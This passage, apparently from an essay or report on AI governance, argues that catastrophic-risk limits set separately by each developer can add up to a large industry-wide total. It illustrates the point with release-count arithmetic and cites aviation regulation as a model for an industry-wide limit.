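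The risks allowed under separate company limits can also add up to a large total. Developers often measure how much risk a new model adds to the risk from existing technology, which sometimes includes their competitors' models. If 20 releases in a year each add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster, each would fall within a limit of 1 in 5,000, but together they would add a chance of about 1 in 500. Preventing this would require an industry-wide limit and a way to divide it among companies, and no company can impose these on its competitors. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.
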